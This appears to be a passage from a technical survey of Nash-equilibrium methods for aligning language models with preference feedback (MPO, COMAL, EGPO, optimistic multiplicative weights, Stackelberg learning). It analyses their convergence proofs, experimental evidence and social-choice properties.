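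Theorem 3.4 states that the policies converge to the original equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction. If the divergence levelled off at some b > 0, the policies would stay in a closed, bounded set that contains no equilibrium. On that set, each round would reduce the divergence by at least a fixed amount, so enough rounds would make it negative, which is impossible. The argument gives no convergence rate, because the fixed amount depends on b and on the game.

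The "linear convergence rate" in the abstract of Wang and colleagues is therefore the rate at which the method approaches each round's regularised equilibrium within that round. It doesn't cover how many rounds the method needs to get close to the original equilibrium.

The inner loop also cannot solve a regularised game exactly in finitely many steps. Theorem 3.7 covers a version that updates the reference every T_k steps, but its proof lets T_k go to infinity. Theorems 3.4 and 3.7 both require exact inner solutions, but Theorem F.4 in the appendix allows approximate ones and bounds the duality gap by order 1/√N after N rounds. Liu and colleagues overlook Theorem F.4 when they cite the other two theorems to object that MPO's theory requires exact inner solutions.

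However, Theorem F.4 does not apply to MPO with a KL penalty. It assumes that the function behind the penalty is smooth, so its gradient cannot change arbitrarily fast. For KL divergence, that function is negative entropy, whose gradient contains log π(y) and changes arbitrarily fast as π(y) approaches zero. The proof uses half the squared Euclidean distance in place of KL divergence. A version for KL could work if every probability stayed above some minimum, but its constants would depend on that minimum, which is tiny for a language model.

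Two later papers that Zhou, Fazel and Du co-wrote disagree about what MPO guarantees. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) lists MPO's convergence to the original equilibrium as asymptotic, with no bound on the number of steps. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists a last-iterate rate of order 1/δ² for reaching a duality gap of δ. The 1/δ² rate matches Theorem F.4, but "asymptotic" is accurate for the KL version with a fixed α.

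### The implemented algorithm freezes the opponent

In MPO's implementation, the current policy and a frozen earlier copy each write one response to every prompt. The current policy's reward is the preference model's probability that its response wins. As in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, training makes a response more likely in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, which comes from one extra response. The loss also contains two KL penalties, one of strength α for diverging from the frozen copy and one of strength 1/η for diverging from the policy at the start of the iteration. Each iteration has four gradient steps, and after T_k iterations the current policy replaces the frozen copy.

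Wang and colleagues set α to 0.2 or 0.3 in their experiments, but these values are not directly comparable to the α in the theorems. The pseudocode, as printed, gives the reward at every token and sums it over the rest of the response, which makes the reward larger relative to the penalty.

A more serious difference is that the frozen copy acts as both reference and opponent. In magnetic mirror descent, the reference stays fixed during a round, but the opponent is always the current policy. Wang and colleagues present the change as a way to save memory while keeping the main idea of Theorem 3.4. They do not derive the consequences of this change, which follow from their update in a few lines of algebra.

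With a frozen opponent, the win rate of each response stays at P(y ≻ π_ref) for the whole round. Starting from π_ref and applying the closed-form update k times gives

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(s_k P(y ≻ π_ref)), where s_k = (1/α)(1 − (1 + ηα)^(−k)).

Each round amounts to one step of plain mirror descent on the original game, with step size s_k, which starts at zero and rises towards 1/α. Varying the step size used within the round changes how s_k rises, but not the form of the result. The next round starts from the new policy, so the whole algorithm is mirror descent with a longer calculation inside each step.

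The convergence proof does not cover this algorithm, which keeps the opponent frozen. Lemma 3.6, which supports Theorem 3.7, refers to the update with a frozen opponent, but its proof uses the bound for an opponent that changes. With a frozen opponent, the inner loop approaches the best penalised reply to the reference policy rather than the regularised equilibrium.

In the running example, α = 0.2, so the limit of s_k is 5, the step size in the earlier mirror-descent table. Two fully converged rounds with a frozen opponent therefore raise the divergence from 0.122 to 0.243 and then 0.435, while two exact rounds lower it to 0.028. Near the equilibrium, a frozen-opponent round multiplies the divergence by about 2.1, and an exact round divides it by the same factor. Lemma 3.6 suggests making T_k large, but in this example, longer rounds with a frozen opponent increase s_k and make the divergence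 grow faster.

This result assumes exact updates and an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. It doesn't imply that MPO will visibly fail on a language model. If training moved the policy only as far as s = 1 in each round, the divergence near the equilibrium of the example would grow by about 4% per round, which would be hard to notice over three or four rounds. The derivation also follows the algorithm as printed, and MPO's code may differ. The code was still unpublished when Zhou and colleagues obtained it from its developers for their comparison.

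A simple remedy is to draw the second response from the current policy and freeze only the reference. This restores the setting of the proof and needs no extra model in memory, because the current policy is already loaded.

### COMAL: the same outer loop with approximate solutions

COMAL uses this arrangement. Its inner loop is INPO, which samples both responses from the current policy while the reference stays fixed. Liu and colleagues developed COMAL independently of MPO and trace its outer loop to Nemirovski's 2004 conceptual prox method.

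Their Theorem 1, like MPO's Theorem 3.4, proves last-iterate convergence when each round is solved exactly. Theorem 3 extends this to rounds solved approximately, provided the KL error in round t shrinks in proportion to 1/t⁴. The inner loop converges geometrically, so the number of inner steps only needs to grow like log t. Neither theorem gives a convergence rate for the original game, but Liu and colleagues get one by solving a single regularised game with a very weak penalty. With α proportional to ε, the inner loop gets within ε of the original equilibrium in about 1/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

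The simulation of the running example used α = 0.1, a step size of 0.3 and 200 rounds of 25 inner steps. COMAL's duality gap fell to around 10⁻¹¹. The gap stayed above 0.1 for mirror descent and SPPO, and levelled off at about 0.06 for INPO with a fixed reference.

The simulation also suggests that the inner solutions can be approximate. Sokota and colleagues' bound guarantees only that 25 steps at these settings will halve the divergence from each round's solution. Theorem 3 would require more steps in later rounds, but a fixed number was enough in this game.

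### EGPO and optimistic updates

Zhou and colleagues avoid the outer loop. EGPO first takes a trial step from the current policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy:

π_trial(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηα) · π_ref(y)^(ηα) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηα) · π_ref(y)^(ηα) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_trial)).

The trial policy is a guess at the policy the step will produce, so the win rates are less out of date. At each step, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks to 1 − ηα times its previous value.

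EGPO approximates the original equilibrium by using a small penalty from the start. If the reference policy is uniform over n responses, the KL penalty is at most α log n for any policy, so an opponent can beat the regularised equilibrium at most ½ + α log n of the time. Setting α = ε/(4 log n) limits the regularised equilibrium's duality gap to ε/2, and enough training brings the total gap below ε. This takes on the order of 1/(ηε) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike MPO's exact rounds, a single run of EGPO does not converge to the original equilibrium, so a smaller ε requires a new run with a weaker penalty.

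The theorem also assumes a uniform reference policy, which language models do not have, and a step size of at most 1/(α + 2n + 1), which is tiny when n counts every possible response. Zhou and colleagues do allow for noise in the estimated win rates. Noise with variance σ² adds 4σ² log(3n)/α to the bound on the divergence from the regularised equilibrium. A weaker penalty reduces the bias but makes this term larger, so getting closer to the original equilibrium takes more accurate comparisons.

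Optimistic multiplicative weights needs no reference policy at all. It replaces the current win rates in mirror descent with a forecast that continues their latest change:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η[2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues proved that its last policy converges geometrically to an equilibrium of the original game after an initial period of slower progress. The proof requires a step size η with ηL < ½ and an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. Unlike an earlier proof, it does not require the equilibrium to be unique, and its constants grow polynomially rather than exponentially as the equilibrium's smallest probability falls.

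The bound on the initial period grows polynomially, but it can still grow very fast because it contains the smallest equilibrium probability raised to the power −6. If the equilibrium is spread evenly over a thousand responses, that factor alone is 10¹⁸.

| Method | Final policy approaches | Proven rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | Regularised equilibrium | Geometric | η ≤ α/L² |
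| MPO, Theorem 3.4 | Original equilibrium | None | Exact solution in every round |
| MPO, Theorem F.4 | Original equilibrium | Gap of order 1/√N after N rounds | Squared distance instead of KL |
| COMAL | Original equilibrium | None | Full-support equilibrium, inner errors that shrink as 1/t⁴ |
| EGPO | Within ε of the original equilibrium | About 1/ε steps for a fixed n | Uniform reference, α proportional to ε, very small steps |
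| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original equilibrium | Geometric after an initial period | Full-support equilibrium, constants that depend on the game |

The full-support condition, which COMAL's theorems also assume, holds in the running example but is unrealistic for language models. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every string, including gibberish, but a string that loses to an equilibrium policy more than half the time has zero probability in every equilibrium. The condition would therefore require even gibberish to tie with the equilibrium policy. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call their assumption mild, and it is weaker than those in some earlier papers. Limiting the model to a small set of plausible responses makes the condition easier to meet.

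Methods based on KL divergence may also be unable to guarantee a fast rate for every game. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues showing that a broad class of algorithms, including optimistic multiplicative weights, can converge arbitrarily slowly in the last iterate even when each player has only two options. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that COMAL has no uniform rate either. They add that methods based on squared distance do have polynomial rates, which fits with Theorem F.4, but they know of no efficient way to run them on a large language model.

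## Does training towards the equilibrium give better models, and is it the right target?

Models trained with MPO and similar methods improve on the models they started from, and often beat models trained with older methods. It is much less clear that training towards the equilibrium is the reason, because some of the experiments use feedback that cannot form a cycle, and most change several parts of the training at once.

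### What MPO achieved

Wang and colleagues first tested MPO on safety. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, on example instructions and answers, then trained it through three rounds of self-play. The prompts came from two safety-training datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH. A preference model of the same size supplied the feedback.

A 7-billion-parameter cost model that was not used in training scored the answers, with lower costs meaning safer answers. GPT-4o, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared each model's answers with the starting model's.

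| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o verdict: win / lose / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% / 21.7% / 26.5% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% / 10.8% / 19.3% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% / 9.6% / 10.9% |
| No self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% / 15.7% / 54.2% |

The improvement over the starting model is large according to both judges. GPT-4o's percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 83 questions, so the 79.5% has a margin of error of about nine points.

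The run without self-play used as many prompts as all three rounds together, yet did no better than round 1 overall. Its costs were close to those of round 1, but GPT-4o preferred its answers over the starting model's much less often than it preferred round 1's. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained without self-play overfits to its opponent. The KL penalty may also explain the result. MPO's frozen copy serves as both opponent and reference, so if this run never replaced the copy, the penalty also kept the model close to its starting point.

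The same problem affects their ablation of the reference policy. MPO did clearly worse when the reference stayed fixed throughout, and Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularised equilibrium. But a fixed reference would also limit a model trained on an ordinary safety score, with no game involved. Separating the two explanations would require a reward-based run that updates its reference on the same schedule.

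A variant called MPO-RT moves the KL penalty from the loss into the reward. The two versions are equivalent in theory, but MPO-RT reached a cost of only −4.81 on PKU-SafeRLHF after three rounds, 6.6 points worse than MPO. That gap is nearly as large as the 7.2 points between MPO and the run without self-play. MPO-RT also used a smaller penalty coefficient, 0.02 instead of 0.2.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with four rounds of self-play on 30,000 prompts. Its average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks of general ability, rose from 33.16 to 33.95. Three quarters of this small gain came in the first round, and the score on one benchmark, MuSR, fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

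MPO also beat PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and iterative DPO on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose scores correlate closely with human votes on chatbots. All three methods started from the same model. The reward model and preference model were trained on the same data and averaged 86.3% and 87.0% accuracy on RewardBench, so better feedback probably doesn't explain MPO's higher score. Tuning might explain it, since PPO and iterative DPO ran mostly on default settings.

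Wang and colleagues did not compare MPO with Nash-MD, SPO, SPPO or INPO, the methods whose guarantees it is meant to improve on. They also did not measure how often their preference models produce cycles, or estimate the best-reply win rate against their trained language models. They chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, which makes it easy to measure. But a single score can represent a single dimension, so safety is a weak test of how well MPO handles conflicting preferences.

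### Comparisons between Nash methods

Zhou and colleagues ran the missing comparison with Nash-MD when they tested EGPO. They treated one fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as the true source of preferences and trained another on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for ten epochs with each method. They selected each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the starting model. The ranges below cover those checkpoints, and the preference model used in training was the judge.

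| Method | Win rate against the start | Win rate against MPO |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77% | 51–53% |
| Nash-MD | 73% | 46–49% |
| Mirror descent | 72–73% | 45–47% |
| MPO | 70–72% | – |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55% | 31–33% |

MPO narrowly beat Nash-MD and narrowly lost to EGPO. The implementation mattered far more. Nash-MD beat Nash-MD-PG about 70% of the time, even though both aim for the same regularised equilibrium, using different losses.

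Zhou and colleagues describe the preferences as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did worse than Nash-MD against the starting model. However, there is no cycle, because all the models they tested fit a single order (EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent) in which each beats every model after it. The result does contradict a single set of Bradley–Terry scores, which would predict that MPO beats Nash-MD 47% to 49% of the time. MPO actually won 51% to 54% of the time. Averaging over prompts can cause such a mismatch even if scores fit every individual prompt.

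Liu and colleagues tested COMAL, which has the same outer loop as MPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained for 18 iterations of 10,000 prompts each and updated the reference policy every six iterations. COMAL won at least 60.2% of comparisons against every other method with the Llama model, and at least 56.8% with Qwen. The judge was again the one that supplied the training preferences, so these comparisons directly test whether a method solves the game it was trained on.

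In the Llama experiment, COMAL's regularisation strength changed after the first six iterations, while each competitor's stayed fixed. Two competitors, INPO and iterative IPO, got worse after six iterations at the weaker setting, so the change in strength may explain part of COMAL's lead. The Qwen experiment is a cleaner comparison because every method used the same fixed strength. COMAL still beat iterative IPO 56.9% of the time and INPO 57.9%, even though Liu and colleagues used each competitor's best checkpoint and COMAL's last one.

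COMAL's lead over iterative IPO mostly disappeared with a different judge. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks judged by GPT-4, COMAL beat INPO in all four comparisons but iterative IPO in only one, even though iterative IPO has no last-iterate guarantee and cycles in the three-response example. Liu and colleagues reply that Arena-Hard compares every model with one fixed opponent, which is not what COMAL optimises. This is a fair point about the theory, but it also means that a policy closer to equilibrium need not score higher on the usual benchmarks.

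Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (2026) extends the game to several opponents. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, describe these opponents as earlier policies or a varied group. If the payoff is the average win rate over the opponents, facing them is the same as facing one opponent that picks among them at random, so the ordinary two-player equilibrium already guarantees an average win rate of at least 50%.

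### Do the gains come from handling cycles?

Preference cycles cannot explain COMAL's lead in its experiment, because the preferences came from an equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry reward models, which never produces a cycle. Always giving the response with the highest summed score is therefore an equilibrium. Ordinary RLHF on the summed scores would have the same target if the KL penalty were negligible, but Liu and colleagues did not include it as a baseline. COMAL's lead must come from how it trains, such as its use of fresh samples or its updated reference.

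Being less constrained to stay near the starting model does not by itself explain COMAL's lead. Iterative IPO, which replaces its reference at every iteration, is even less constrained and still lost to COMAL. This suggests that how often the reference changes matters, but it is not evidence about cycles.

Some Nash methods are also hard to tell apart from ordinary ones in practice. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* points out that the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization minimises exactly the DPO loss on newly sampled answers. Any advantage it has over DPO on a fixed dataset must therefore come from the data.

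The Nash-MD summarisation experiment came closest to isolating the effect of the preference model, and its results showed plain self-play roughly tied with RLHF. None of these experiments keeps the sampling, reference schedule and tuning fixed while changing only whether the feedback can represent cyclic preferences.

### Exploration

On-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model, have a weakness of their own. A model learns only about answers that it already tends to give. In June 2026, Nan and colleagues proved that this can be very costly for INPO. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap of the regularised game stays above a constant as long as the total number of samples is below about

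(δ/4) · e^(1/(4α)),

where α is the strength of the KL penalty. For δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, that is about 900 million samples.

This is a worst case, and language models seem to start far from it. Nan and colleagues ran INPO with a default α of 0.0025, for which the formula gives more than 10⁴¹ samples, yet INPO improved the model substantially in three rounds. A pretrained model presumably gives good answers often enough for INPO to find them.

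Their remedy, ENPO, adds a term to each update to keep the new policy close to its own recent answers. It also adds an explorer policy, which looks for answers where the comparisons collected so far leave the most room for error. With both, the bound no longer grows exponentially in 1/α.

DENPO, a version that needs less computation, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 47.9%, against 45.8% for INPO and 40.8% for XPO, an exploration method based on the Bradley–Terry model. These are averages over three training runs, at each method's best step size. DENPO had no advantage at INPO's default step size. Its advantage came from still working at steps eight times larger, where INPO scored below the starting model. A single reward model supplied all the training feedback, so these gains don't come from handling cyclic preferences either.

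### The case for the equilibrium

The main argument for the equilibrium is that no other policy beats it more than half the time. Wang and colleagues also cite its good properties in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium always gives that response.

The equilibrium also does not depend on how many versions of a response are available. In the running example, b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% and a beats c 80%, and a balanced Bradley–Terry fit ranks c first. Suppose we add a paraphrase of a that ties with a and does equally well against b and c. The expected number of wins is now 1.4 for a and its paraphrase, 1.9 for b and 1.3 for c. The top response changes from c to b, and c falls to last place, although preferences between the original responses have not changed. In equilibrium,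 a and its paraphrase share the probability of 4/11 that a had before. This matters for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

### Strength of preference

A win rate measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 51% of people get a utility of 0.01 from response x and 0 from response y, while the other 49% get 0 from x and 1 from y. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, x wins 51% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always gives x. Average utility is then about 0.005, whereas always giving y would yield 0.49.

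The problem is smaller if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model and picks x over y with probability σ(k[u(x) − u(y)]), where their utilities u lie between 0 and 1. With k = 10, the people who slightly prefer x pick it only 52% of the time, and the others almost never pick it. x then wins 27% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always answers y.

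This model also limits how much average utility the equilibrium can lose. Let U be the average utility of an equilibrium policy, and let y* be the response with the highest average utility. For a random person and a random answer from the policy, switching to y* may raise or lower that person's utility. Let G be the average gain and L the average loss over all such cases, counting zero where there is none.

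At equilibrium, y* wins at most half the time. A gain of size d raises its chance of winning above one half by at least d(σ(k) − ½), because σ is concave for positive inputs. A loss of size d lowers it by at most kd/4, because the slope never exceeds k/4. Hence

G ≤ cL, where c = k/(4σ(k) − 2).

The loss L cannot exceed U, since nobody can lose more utility than the policy gave them. The average utility of y* is therefore

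U + G − L ≤ U + (c − 1)L ≤ cU.

So the best response is at most c times as good as the equilibrium on average. The factor c is 1.3 for k = 2, 5 for k = 10, and about k/2 for large k. Social choice theorists call this kind of worst-case ratio a method's distortion.

The only property of the policy that the proof uses is that no response beats it more than half the time. A reward-maximising policy lacks that property when preferences form a cycle, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But the bound also assumes exact preferences and no KL penalty, and it becomes weak when people choose consistently even between answers they barely distinguish.

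### Randomness and minorities

When no response beats or ties with all the others, the equilibrium has to randomise. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) argue that this is undesirable where users need consistent and reliable answers. The objection is strongest when people's preferences form cycles but an organisation needs one policy, such as how a chatbot should handle a type of complaint. It matters less for factual questions, where the correct answer probably beats the alternatives, so the equilibrium gives it every time.

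The equilibrium's probabilities also do not match the share of people who rank each response first. Suppose 45% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. Pásztor and colleagues' formula gives equilibrium probabilities of 60% for A, 10% for B and 30% for C. B therefore appears a third as often as C, although 35% of people rank B first and only 20% rank C first.

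Without a cycle, a minority can do even worse. If 60% of people prefer one style of answer and 40% prefer another, the equilibrium always uses the majority's style. The 50% guarantee holds only for the population as a whole, so the minority may prefer the alternative every time. Ordinary RLHF has the same problem. Putting information about the user in the prompt would help, because the equilibrium can differ from prompt to prompt. Nan and colleagues describe another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward for each group and trains the model to do better for whichever group it currently serves worst.

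### Taking turns instead

Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a Leader gives an answer and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The Leader therefore picks the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. Without a KL penalty, neither player needs to randomise.

In the running example, the Leader answers c. The Follower replies to c with a, to a with b, and to b with c, so repeatedly asking it for a better answer produces all three answers in a cycle.

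This could help a user whose taste differs from the majority's. If three equally large groups have the cyclical rankings above, the Nash policy picks each response a third of the time. A user then sees their favourite within two independent samples 56% of the time, and within three 70%. With a Leader and a Follower, the figures are 67% and 100%. However, a Nash policy that avoided repeating responses would do just as well in this example, so the advantage comes from conditioning on earlier responses.

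Pásztor and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a preference model trained on human ratings as the judge. The Leader tied with Nash-MD-PG, and the Follower beat Nash-MD-PG 59% of the time. The Follower gets a second attempt, but this doesn't explain the whole result. When they asked the Nash-MD-PG model to improve its own answers, the new answers won only 49% of the time, while the Follower's improvements beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time.

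In an 8-billion-parameter version, training raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 8.8% to 44.6% for the Follower and 35.0% for the Leader. But on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, the Follower's score fell from 67.5% to 61.9%, while the Leader's rose to 71.7%. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer context may have caused the Follower's drop, since the starting model's score also fell when it acted as a Follower.

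The turn-taking game does not keep the 50% guarantee for a single answer. In the running example, a user who sees only the Leader's answer c would prefer answer a 80% of the time, while no alternative beats the Nash policy more than half the time. The Stackelberg approach is therefore better suited to tasks where users can ask for another attempt, such as drafting or summarising, than to tasks where the first answer is final.
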